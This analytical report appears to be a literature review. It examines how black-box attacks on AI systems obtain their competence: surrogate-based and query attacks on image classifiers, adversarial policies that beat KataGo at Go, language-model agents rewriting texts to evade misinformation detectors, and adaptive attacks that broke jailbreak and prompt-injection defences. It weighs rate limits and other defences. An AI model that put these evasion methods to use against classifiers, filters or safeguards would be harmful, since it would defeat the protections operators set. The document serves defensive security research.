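The accuracies in the table count pictures that the target would have misclassified even without an attack, so they are not the complement of an attack success rate. Comparing them directly with the percentages of Djilani and colleagues would be misleading. Comparing rows within the table is safer because they use the same targets and photographs.

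A defence that combines networks can inherit weaknesses from any of them. Djilani and colleagues tested one that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with older and simpler defences. They suggest this was probably because the attackers' ordinary surrogates resembled the ordinary network in the mixture.

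A system that resists query-based attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to transfer attacks, and vice versa. A defence's strength also depends partly on what others have published. For example, releasing a robust network gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other robust networks.

### Surrogates made from the target's replies

Some attackers query the target to build a surrogate, then attack without further queries. Papernot and colleagues did this in 2016 and sent no queries about the pictures they eventually wanted to alter. The final step was a transfer attack, but much of the information behind it came from the earlier queries to the target.

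An attacker who has trained a surrogate can reuse it for any number of photographs, whereas a query attack such as the pixel program starts again with each one. The attacker can also test candidates on the surrogate unobserved, much as someone with a stolen password file can test guesses offline.

Copying a network can take a very large number of queries at the start. Suya and colleagues report that methods of this kind fail on complex image classification, and they mention a newer one that needs at least four million queries even for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny and have only ten possible labels. The pixel program could typically attack about 4,000 pictures, one at a time, with four million queries. The comparison is rough because that program attacked a different kind of picture, but it suggests that copying a network from scratch is worthwhile only for an attacker with many pictures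 to alter.

Suya and colleagues note that the surrogate only needs to have the same vulnerabilities as the target, which should be easier than making it agree with the target on every input. They also expect that an attacker could use fewer queries by starting from a ready-made network and adjusting it based on the target's replies, but they did not test this possibility.

### Targeted success with three queries

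Cai and colleagues combined surrogates and queries in an attack that needs hardly any queries. They gave each of 20 public surrogate networks a weight and computed the change to a picture that best fooled the weighted combination. They first queried the target with the picture computed from equal weights. If that failed, they computed two new pictures, one with a single network's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered. They sent both to the target, kept the weights whose picture came closer to fooling it, and went on to the next network.

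The targeted attacks could change each colour value by at most 16 and use at most 50 queries per picture. On 1,000 pictures, they succeeded against VGG-19 95.9% of the time, with an average of 3.0 queries, and against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 more than 99% of the time, with an average of 1.8. The two best earlier methods in the comparison also used surrogates, but they averaged between 70 and 101 queries and succeeded 85% to 95% of the time.

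On this evidence, most of the information came from the surrogates. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the first query fooled VGG-19 in 54% of cases, before the target had returned anything. Success rose to 96% within 50 queries. The target's replies could have contributed only to that rise of 42 percentage points, and they guided a search over 20 weights rather than more than 150,000 colour values.

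Cai and colleagues also tested a version of the attack with white-box access to the target, which let it compute exactly how each weight affected the outcome. It did no better than the version with queries, which shows that the search needed little detail about the target. In a search over individual colour values, white-box access would save thousands of queries.

Cai and colleagues also attacked six networks that returned only labels. They ran the search against VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target and saved every picture the search produced. They then sent the saved pictures to the real target in order until one worked, using the target's replies only to decide when to stop. Against five of the six networks, nearly every targeted attack eventually succeeded.

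The replies in this experiment only identified which of the saved pictures worked. If there were 50 pictures, that is at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, per photograph. Everything else about the change came from networks the attacker already had. The method resembles random sampling with a high chance of success on each draw, as with the Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues, except that the attacker computed the candidates rather than drawing them at random.

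The sixth network was ViT-L-16, a Transformer unlike most of the surrogates. The first picture worked in 18% of cases, and at least one picture worked in 63%. The attacker sent the list in a fixed order, so the target's replies did not guide this improvement. A series of different attempts can raise the success rate substantially even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. This may also explain some of the rise from 54% to 96% against VGG-19, but Cai and colleagues don't report results with randomly chosen weights, which would show how much.

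The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, whose networks and full list of labels the researchers didn't know. It changed the top label of 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries and changing each colour value by at most 12. The attack was untargeted, and its task was easier than that of Guo and colleagues, who had to remove the top three labels. The result still shows that public networks trained on ImageNet shared many errors with a commercial service in 2022.

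The method requires computing time and surrogate networks, which the query count does not measure. Preparing one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The attacker also needs a varied collection of networks for the same task. Cai and colleagues could choose from 56 public ImageNet classifiers, and they acknowledge that other tasks may not have as many available. With only four surrogates, the success rate was much lower, though it rose quickly with the number of queries.

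Adversarial training shows how much the method depends on its surrogates. Djilani and colleagues ran it with ten ordinary surrogates and the tighter limit of 4. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81.1% of pictures, but only 2.8% on an adversarially trained version of the same network. Quadrupling the number of queries still left a large gap. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, succeeded on 16.1% against the adversarially trained network. Adjusting the weights only selects among directions that the surrogates provide, so feedback cannot add a new direction if none of those suits the target.

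When Djilani and colleagues added robust networks to the collection of surrogates, the method's success against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, compared with 8.7% for the Square Attack. Premise 4, that nothing the attacker has besides the target's replies accounts for most of an attack's success, is plainly false of this attack on undefended networks. Against robust networks, the attacker does best with both suitable surrogates and the target's replies.

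### Similar capability and similar errors

Some developers of language models publish their models' parameters, and an attacker can use such an open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed one. The best open-weight models are not necessarily the best surrogates, even though they are closest to the closed models in capability. A transfer attack needs the surrogate and the target to fail on the same inputs, and two models with similar capability, as measured by test scores, may fail on different ones.

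Among image classifiers, similarity in size or architecture often does not predict whether an attack will transfer. Awad and colleagues used surrogates that were smaller than their targets, yet attacks prepared on the robust surrogates reduced the accuracy of robust targets to 13.2%. Djilani and colleagues list several theories, including one that attacks prepared on simpler networks tend to transfer better to complex ones. Conversely, an ordinary network and a robust one with the same architecture shared so few errors that transfer almost always failed.

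Some evidence points the other way. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, two modern, high-performing families. But ConvNeXt borrows design ideas from Transformers, so the two may share errors because of similar design rather than similar performance. Models near the frontier may likewise resemble each other because developers use similar data and methods. Their capability would then indicate shared errors but not cause them.

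The rates for image classifiers cannot be used as estimates for language models. Djilani and colleagues left models such as GPT and Llama out of their tests and considered research on making such models robust too new for a benchmark. The attacker's goal also differs, because someone who wants a harmful answer has to get around the model's training to refuse, which each developer carries out separately. Two models that are equally good at mathematics and programming could still refuse different requests.

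How an open-weight model was trained may therefore matter more than its test scores. If its developer trained it on the closed model's answers, including refusals, it would resemble the surrogate of Papernot and colleagues, but the developer would already have collected the target's replies. Such a model might share the closed model's errors even if it were much less capable, while a model trained independently to the closed model's standard might share fewer of them.

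When a second language model writes the attacker's requests, as in one of the attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin tested, a more capable model may write better requests whether or not it makes the same mistakes as the target. A rise in success after the release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore not show that it was a better surrogate. To test whether it was, researchers would have to prepare attacks on several open-weight models by the same method and compare how often the attacks work on the closed model, without using the closed model's replies to adjust them.

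## Whether the target supplies the attacker's competence

Stanford's *Lecture 2* (2022), from a course on puzzles and games, explains how a person who barely knows the rules of chess can play two masters at once and be certain of not losing both games. The novice plays White against one master, Anna, and Black against the other, Boris. The novice waits for Boris to open, plays his move against Anna, then plays her reply against Boris. Both boards show the same game, so Anna and Boris are in effect playing each other. If one of them wins, the novice wins one game and loses the other, and if they draw, the novice draws both.

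According to Premise 4, the attacker succeeds mainly because of the target's replies, not anything else the attacker has. This is exactly true of the chess relay, because every good move the novice makes comes from an opponent. Thieves can open a locked door in the same way. One holds a device to the door's card reader while an accomplice stands near an employee who has a valid smart card in her bag. The thieves pass the reader's messages to the card and the card's answers back to the reader, and the door opens even if neither thief can read the messages.

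A relay is limited because it only passes on skill that the target already has. However strong Anna and Boris are, the novice scores one point out of two. The novice also learns nothing about either master's mistakes, and would lose to the next opponent.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's strength depends on how far it looks ahead, which researchers measure in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at this setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

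Someone relaying moves between two copies of KataGo would score 50%, so an adversary that scores higher must have something besides KataGo's skill. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. An attacker who relied on KataGo's evaluations would have considered this plan hopeless.

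During training, Wang and colleagues could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they could not see the network's parameters. They call this gray-box access, but in this report's terms it is a black-box attack with score feedback, since the network returns a probability for every possible move. The adversary started with random parameters and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then the latest version with more and more search. Training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

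An earlier adversary exploited a different error after far less training. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when passing lost the game, and it won 99.9% of the time. After Wang and colleagues added a rule forbidding such passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They found the ring attack by repeating the training against the patched program.

The adversary did worse as KataGo searched more. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move. A relay would have scored 50% however much KataGo searched, but an attack that exploits errors should weaken with extra search, because the search removes some of those errors.

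The adversary won far less often against two other strong programs that it had never trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. It was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Both programs nevertheless have the weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players later beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs in the same way. The expert learned from the adversary which error to exploit, but supplied the ordinary playing skill that the adversary lacks.

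### Go programs with defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this defence. They also trained their own Transformer-based Go program to test whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. The table combines their results with an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, and compares the original adversary with versions trained further against each program.

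| Target | Original adversary | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Later KataGo with more such training | 0% | 92% |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The visit counts are for the target's search. In the first and third rows, the target searched much more in the second test, which made it harder to beat, so the difference in search cannot explain the adversary's improvement. The original adversary already had the general strategy, a trained network and a search method, but without experience of the new target it won almost no games. However, the further training added computing time as well as the target's replies. In the second row, this training took 8% of the computing used for the defended program.

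Nearly all the reliable new attacks still capture a ring and change only its shape or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but defended programs that could handle one variant failed against the next. One adversary, which Tseng and colleagues started from an early stage of training, learned a new kind of attack. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repetition prevents KataGo from recapturing a stone. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

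Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. Each new defender soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, yet the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. They then trained another adversary that had never met the intermediate defenders. It beat the last defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, attack used 18 times as much computing as defence. Defending against a known adversary took little computing, but an adversary that could keep learning from the target still found a way to beat it by using more.

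### Other sources of competence

The Go adversary also had resources that KataGo's replies did not provide. Wang and colleagues built it on KataGo's published network design and training method. They could train it against easier opponents because KataGo's developers publish every earlier version. Neither paper reports whether the attack would have worked without these resources.

Attackers of image classifiers bring a different kind of knowledge. Cai and colleagues note that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions searched, so designers look for a smaller space in which errors are still common. Guo and colleagues restricted the search to smooth waves. Designers can also draw random directions from a small subspace and use a surrogate's gradient as a guide. Or they can train a generator in advance that turns a short list of numbers into a change to the picture,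 and search only over those numbers. Some methods use the target's replies to improve the surrogates, but Cai and colleagues describe the gains as very slight.

For attacks on text, a language model can propose the inputs. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities In Black-box NLP Pipelines* (2026) tested such an attack on four misinformation detectors that check claims against evidence. One language-model agent rewrote each text while keeping its meaning, and a second refined the strategy based on the verdicts. The agents received only yes-or-no verdicts and could make ten queries. They evaded the systems built on modern language models 19.95% to 40.34% of the time. Token-level attacks prepared on surrogates succeeded at most 3.90% of the time.

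Replies of this kind can do very little to steer an attack. Suppose the attacker starts afresh with each text, learns only whether a rewrite got through, and stops at the first success. Every reply before the last must then be "detected", so the attacker could produce the same rewrites in advance by assuming that each one had failed, and send them as a fixed list. The replies would only determine when the attack ends, and the rest of its competence would have to come from the models and the people who instructed them. The replies can steer the search if the agents carry lessons from one text to the next, because some earlier attempts will have succeeded.

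This argument applies to any attacker with such feedback, however capable the attacker's model is. It doesn't apply to the Boundary Attack, which receives a mix of yes and no answers because it starts from a picture the target already misclassifies. It also doesn't apply when a target answers in words, because differences between refusals may suggest what to try next.

An attacker also needs a way to recognise success. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and with a classifier, the returned label shows whether the attack worked. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model may need a person or another model to judge whether the answer is any good. If each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of success, a few hundred attempts almost always include a success, but an attacker who can't recognise it has to pick an answer at random and is right 2% of the time.

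### Removing one source at a time

The natural way to test this is to run an attack twice, once in full and once with one source of the attacker's competence replaced by something uninformative, keeping the number of queries and the permitted size of the change the same. For example, researchers could replace the target's replies with those recorded during an attack on a different input. The attack would make just as many comparisons, but their results would have nothing to do with the current input.

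No study discussed here does this for every source. The table lists the closest comparisons. The three on images come from *Square Attack*, Guo and colleagues, and Suya and colleagues.

| Source | Comparison | With the source | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's replies | Go adversary with and without training against the Transformer program | 78% of games won | 2.5% |
| Choice of changes | Squares or unstructured random changes | 73 queries on average | 401 |
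| Knowledge of pictures | Smooth waves or single pixels | 582 queries (median) | 944 |
| Surrogates | Random search with and without four surrogates | 117 queries on average | 2,317 |
| Language model | Rewriting whole texts or changing tokens | 20% to 40% evasion | at most 3.9% |
| Judge | None found | | |

In the three picture comparisons, removing the source made the attack slower but hardly less successful. In the Go comparison, removing the replies made the attack fail almost every time. This pattern favours premise 4 for searches that can make many queries. The result would be different for an attacker limited to 200 queries, since the average attack without surrogates needs more than 2,000.

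The language-model comparison is the hardest to interpret. Rewriting a whole text changes more than altering a few tokens, and the token attacks relied on surrogates because they could not work within the same restrictions. The gap therefore reflects the language model's ability, its freedom to make larger changes and the different use of queries. A cleaner experiment would give a weaker language model the same freedom to rewrite whole texts.

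Tseng and colleagues removed one source of competence more directly by switching off look-ahead in the adversary that had won 81% of its games. It then won 13%. But the adversary also uses look-ahead to query the target's network during play, so this removed both planning and feedback.

Two sources of competence may also substitute for each other, which makes it difficult to measure what each contributes. Against the robust classifier Swin-L, Djilani and colleagues had 8.2% success with robust surrogates alone, 8.7% with queries alone and 12.6% with queries and a mixed set of surrogates. Compared with the combined attack, losing either source eliminates about a third of the successes. Someone who removed one source at a time might conclude that neither matters much, although an attacker without either would be back to random sampling. These figures only illustrate the problem, because they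 come from three different attacks rather than one attack with parts removed. Researchers have to remove the sources in combination as well as one at a time.

### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a measure of how much a search gains from everything that helps it. Let p be the probability that random sampling succeeds and q the probability that the search succeeds. The difficulty of the problem is −log₂ p bits, and the difficulty that remains with help is −log₂ q bits. The difference is the active information:

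I₊ = log₂(q / p)

In their example, a lock has five wheels with ten digits each, and the searcher has eight tries. The chance of success is 8 in 100,000, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If the searcher knows all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, a difficulty of 8.6 bits. Knowing the digits are even therefore reduces the difficulty by 5 bits, one for each wheel.

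If an attack succeeds on 95% of inputs and random sampling on 0.1%, the active information is log₂ 950, or about 9.9 bits. This figure means little unless both searches were allowed the same number of queries. If 0.1% is the success rate of a single random try, then 3,000 random tries also succeed 95% of the time and yield the same 9.9 bits, even though no try uses the results of earlier ones. Dembski and Marks count repeated queries as a source of active information, contributing about log₂ Q bits for Q queries when success is rare.

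The measure also depends on what counts as random sampling. Co and colleagues found that Perlin noise roughly doubled a classifier's median error compared with uniform noise, so switching the baseline from uniform to Perlin noise can lower an attack's score by about a bit. Mistakes by the judge matter more. Suppose the true success rates are 20% for the attack and 0.1% for sampling, which gives 7.6 bits. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the rates appear to be 20.8% and 1.1%. The active information then falls to 4.2 bits, because the false successes multiply the sampling rate by eleven but barely change the attack's rate.

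Dembski and Marks allow other baselines, so the same formula can express the result of a removal test. For the Transformer Go program, experience of the target was worth log₂(78 / 2.5), or about 5 bits, of active information. Active information is a single total for the replies, the designers' knowledge and everything else that differs between the two searches, so it does not by itself show where those bits came from.

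### The dispute over where the information comes from

Besides measuring such information, Dembski and Marks write that it "results from the action of the programmer", who decides how knowledge about the problem enters the search, and they object to describing evolutionary algorithms as creators of new information. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of an intelligent agent. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he had already applied the no free lunch theorem to evolution, arguing that natural selection could not succeed unless someone had fitted the search to the problem. He concluded that "all our evidence points to intelligence" as the only source of the complexity found in living things. A January 2026 episode of the podcast ID the Future, *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, presents his current position as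 a law that searches redistribute information from existing sources and never create it.

One of the worked cases in the 2009 paper closely resembles the pixel program. The search has to find a string of L binary digits. It flips one digit at random and keeps the change if the new string matches the target in more places. Starting with every digit wrong, it needs on average

L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L)

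flips. For 131 digits that is about 715, while guessing whole strings would take around 10³⁹ tries. Dembski and Marks compare the replies to a children's game in which a player hears "warmer" or "colder", and they count these replies as external knowledge. In a black-box attack, the target itself provides that knowledge. Their accounting is therefore compatible with premise 4, provided that the programmer gets credit for the flipping rule and the target for the 131 digits.

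Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, responded to Dembski's book, not the later measure. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, points out that averaging over all possible functions amounts to giving every input an independent random value. If fitness worked this way, knowing how well an organism survives would not help predict how well a relative that differs by one mutation survives. He concludes that Dembski's argument is irrelevant to evolutionary biology. He also replied to Dembski and Marks directly, and The Panda's Thumb announced that reply in *Häggström* (2007), under a heading that called the uniform distribution a model assumption. Dembski and Marks defend the assumption with an old principle that outcomes are equally likely when nothing is known about them.

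In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) replied to a paper by Dembski, Ewert and Marks. They imagine an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ in one base. In each generation, the organism moves to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than itself. Its chance of reaching the fittest sequence of all after one move is about 3,001 times that of a random draw, which is 11.6 bits of active information with no designer involved. Felsenstein and English add that this holds even if each sequence's fitness is random and unrelated to the others, and that the organism then typically stops at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

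This part of the reply compares a single random draw with a search that examines thousands of sequences. Someone who draws 3,001 sequences at random also has 3,001 times the chance of finding the best one, and the best of 6,000 random sequences typically beats 99.98% of the rest. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the climber has no advantage over random drawing on a random surface when both make the same number of queries.

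Their second point is stronger. Distant parts of a physical system usually interact weakly, so a small change in DNA tends to have a limited effect, and the effects of two changes often add up. This makes fitness surfaces much smoother than random ones. On the smoothest possible surface, 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting sequences lead to the best one within 49 moves, which amounts to about 356 bits of active information. The climber examines at most about 147,000 sequences on the way, which accounts for only 17 of those bits, and the smoothness accounts for the rest. But there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences in all, so the chance of success is still only about 1 in 10⁴⁹⁵. A large amount of active information therefore does not imply a competent search. Felsenstein and English reply that evolution does not need to find the best sequence.

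Felsenstein and English are right that ordinary regularity can supply active information without anyone intending it to. The search needs only a rule that fits the regularity. They leave the question of whether someone designed the laws of physics to cosmologists. A classifier's regularity does come from the people who designed and trained it, but they were trying to label photographs, not help an attacker.

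Dembski and Marks are right that choosing a rule because it fits puts knowledge into the search. That choice explains more of the result when the inputs have more in common. The pixel program uses the same rule for every photograph, but the pixels that matter can differ between photographs, so the program has to find them from the replies. When many photographs share a weakness, as with Perlin noise, a designer can build the answer into the attack once, and the attack then needs few replies or none.

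### "Borrowed intelligence" or "information about errors"

An attacker borrows a target's intelligence if the attacker uses the target's output as skilled work. The chess novice does this with every move. One attack in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments does it by having the target model paraphrase the attacker's requests. Papernot and colleagues did it in part, because they trained their surrogate to copy the target's ability to sort pictures and then looked for errors in the copy.

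The pixel program and the Go adversary obtain information about their targets' errors but do not acquire their targets' skill. The pixel program cannot label a photograph, and the Go adversary loses to amateurs. A target's skill can even hinder the attack, as KataGo's deeper search did. The term "borrowed intelligence" would therefore be misleading, because it suggests that an attack must become more capable as its target does.

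Neither phrase fits the attacks that use the fewest queries. When Cai and colleagues fooled a classifier with the first picture they sent, the information about errors came from other networks. When a language model rewrites a text to get past a detector, the attacker borrows intelligence, but mostly from a model other than the target. Premise 4 is false of these attacks, although it holds reasonably well for the pixel program and other searches that start with little and make many queries.

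The adversary in the Go attack needed an enormous number of KataGo's replies to find the ring strategy. A strong human player can now learn the strategy from game records and use it against other programs without first collecting replies from them.

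## Tests for a principled defence, applied to rate limits

The target's replies account for most of the success of attacks that start with little and make many queries. It doesn't follow that an operator who rations the replies has a sound defence. A defence may have stopped every attack that anyone has tried on it and still fail against the next one. A principled defence should pass five tests:

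1. It names the attacker it is meant to stop and the resource it limits, such as queries, accounts or computing power.
2. It holds even if the attacker knows how it works.
3. It gives a cost or a probability of success that the operator can calculate.
4. The attacker can't get round it by using another source of information.
5. Honest users can bear it.

Some defences are possible only if they assume that the attacker has a limited amount of a particular resource. Głuch and Urbanke point out that for some tasks nobody can produce a model that withstands an attacker with unlimited resources, but a defence against an attacker with a limited number of queries may still exist.

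The assumption that the attacker knows the design is standard in computer security and goes back to Kerckhoffs's work on ciphers in 1883. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied it to 12 recent defences for language models, meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers or third parties from planting instructions in the text a model reads. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Keeping a design secret is also difficult, because an attacker can infer it from failed attempts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the attacker keeps learning about a fixed defence that does not adapt to the attacker.

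An attack can require a calculable amount of work and still be feasible. Nasr and colleagues distinguish computations beyond the reach of current technology from those that take a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours, and they don't consider the second kind true computational security. A defence that falls short of that standard can still deter attackers who would spend more on the attack than they would gain from it.

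### Removing a weakness or hiding the way to it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were published with a claim, but no proof, that they could withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking built into a defence's design.

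Some of these defences cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, the attacker can run this step normally but compute the gradient as if it changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over the many steps of an attack. Other defences altered each picture at random, so the attacker averaged the gradient over many random alterations. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially.

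Adversarial training, one of the nine defences, did not rely on hiding the gradient. It still classified 47% of small photographs correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which was consistent with its designers' claims. It had removed some of the errors within that limit, while seven of the other defences had mostly made errors harder to find.

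A defender can check for the signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues list, which include black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones and random sampling finding adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. For example, the Boundary Attack, a black-box method, succeeded on distilled networks that had defeated a gradient-based attack.

A rate limit doesn't remove the target's errors either. But hiding information can be a sound defence, as with passwords. The seven defences failed because they were meant to stop attackers who already had everything needed to reconstruct the missing gradient. A rate limit withholds replies that the attacker can't compute, so its soundness depends on whether the attacker can find a substitute for them.

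### Limits on guessing passwords

Login systems have limited guessing for decades. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, require a limit for several login methods, including six-digit codes from a phone app. After at most 100 consecutive failures on an account, the service must disable the method the attacker was using. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account.

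With a random six-digit code, the chance of a correct guess within 100 tries is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. No strategy improves on this, because each wrong guess rules out one code and reveals nothing about the others. The operator can calculate the risk from the length of the code alone. Passwords that people choose offer less protection, because an attacker can start with the common ones. The password check in Tenex offered hardly any protection, despite its three-second delay, because each reply narrowed down the remaining possibilities.

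A limit on the rate of guesses still lets their total number grow over time. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a security standard for web applications, allows up to 100 failed attempts per hour on an account. Over a year, that is 876,000 attempts, which would give an attacker an 88% chance of finding a fixed six-digit code. OWASP also lists controls to use alongside the limit, such as increasing delays between attempts.

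Even a limit on total guesses can turn into a rate limit. NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the real user logs in, so that honest users aren't locked out. If that user logs in every day, an attacker could make up to about 100 guesses between logins, or 36,500 a year, for a 3.6% chance of success. Without a concession like this, anyone could lock a stranger out of an account by entering 100 wrong codes.

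These limits apply only to online guessing, where every guess goes through the login page. Services usually store passwords in a scrambled form, and an attacker who steals the password file can scramble guesses and compare the results on their own computer, where the login limit doesn't apply. At a million guesses per second, trying every six-digit code takes one second.

In an attack on a classifier, a surrogate model serves the same purpose as a stolen password file. It is less reliable because it shares only some of the target's errors, whereas checking a guess against the file always gives the same result as the login page.

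### Making replies useless to the attacker

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with encrypted messages, and they made the replies useless to attackers instead of limiting their number. RSA encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Under the PKCS #1 standard, the sender pads the message in a fixed format before encrypting it. A server that decrypts a message checks this format, and some servers revealed whether the check had succeeded.

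In 1998, Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that this one bit per reply is enough to decrypt an intercepted message. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a number, encrypts it with the public key and multiplies the intercepted ciphertext by the result. This multiplies the hidden message by the chosen number.
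2. The attacker submits the product to the server.
3. If the server reports valid padding, the multiplied message must lie in a known narrow range, which rules out most values of the original.
4. The attacker repeats this with new numbers until only one value remains.

SSL 3.0, then a standard way to secure web connections, was vulnerable to the attack. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* reports that the attack needs a few hundred thousand ciphertexts. Like the Boundary Attack, the attack is adaptive and uses only yes-or-no replies.

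A rate limit would have slowed it down, but cryptographers wanted a stronger guarantee, which they define by a game. The attacker names two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker may then ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext, as well as having done so beforehand. The scheme is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack if, for every attacker with feasible computing power,

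P(the attacker names the right message) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is negligibly small. The attacker can make as many queries as computing power allows, but the replies don't help. In typical schemes, the receiver rejects almost any ciphertext that the attacker has altered, so the attacker could have predicted the reply.

Also in 1998, Cramer and Shoup published the first efficient scheme with a proof of this property from standard assumptions, and a revision of PKCS #1 introduced a new form of padding for the same purpose. However, the padding's design made servers likely to leak information between decrypting a message and checking its integrity, and such a leak allowed an attack with far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher's. A guarantee of this kind covers only the replies included in the proof.

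This solution is hard to apply to a classifier. Rejecting an altered version of someone else's ciphertext inconveniences nobody, because an honest sender has no reason to submit one. But a classifier's customers do submit cropped, compressed and retouched photographs, and they expect useful answers. An attacker can use the same answers to learn whether the last change helped.

### How long a rate limit delays an attack

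An operator who can't make replies useless can still make them scarce. If each account may send r queries a day, an attacker with a accounts who continues for t days can complete an attack of N queries only if

r × a × t ≥ N

Suppose an attack needs N = 10,000 queries and each account is limited to r = 100 queries a day. The attack takes 100 days with one account, ten days with ten accounts, and one day with 100 accounts. The attacker can use all the accounts on the same picture, choosing the next query from one account based on the reply to another. Even an attack that sends its queries one at a time can fit 10,000 into a day if each takes no more than 8.6 seconds.

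The limit stops an attack if the attacker can't increase the number of accounts (a) or the time (t) enough. Otherwise it only delays the attack. Accounts may be tied to something hard to obtain, such as employment at a particular company. Time may run out if the attacker wants to send a message about an event next week, or if the operator replaces the target every month and earlier replies become useless. With monthly replacement, one account can send 3,000 queries before the target changes, so an attack that needs 10,000 queries requires four accounts.

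A delay matters more to attackers who need many successes. At 100 queries a day, one account takes about ten days to make the pixel program's median of 944 queries. An attacker who wants to get one picture past a filter may be willing to wait that long, but one who wants to alter 1,000 pictures a day would need more than 9,000 accounts, unless they can reuse what they learn from one picture on others.

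The limit also does little if failures are common enough to find by random sampling. If each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of success, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once with the first day's 100 queries.

N is the hardest number to obtain. An operator can measure how many queries known attacks need, but a better attack may need fewer, and the proven lower bounds are much too small to help with ordinary classifiers. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. At 100 queries a day on one account, that shortens the attack from nearly three years to between one and 100 days. A limit chosen to stop the Boundary Attack would therefore have become inadequate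 even if the target had not changed.

The price of a query offers little extra protection. At the rate Google charged Guo and colleagues, an attack of 100,000 queries costs $150 and one of 10,000 costs $15, so a rate limit makes an attack expensive only if accounts or waiting are expensive.

A rate limit has to be high enough for honest customers to use the service. A business that sorts thousands of product photographs can't work with 100 queries a day. Debenedetti and colleagues note that in 2023 Facebook let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. At 2,400 queries a day, one account can finish an attack of 10,000 queries in just over four days.

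### Attackers with many accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker create any number of accounts but assume that each takes some money or effort to set up, such as a fee, a valid credit card or a phone number. They measure the difficulty of an attack by how many accounts the operator cancels before it succeeds. This identifies the limited resource clearly, but the defence gives little protection if accounts are easy to obtain.

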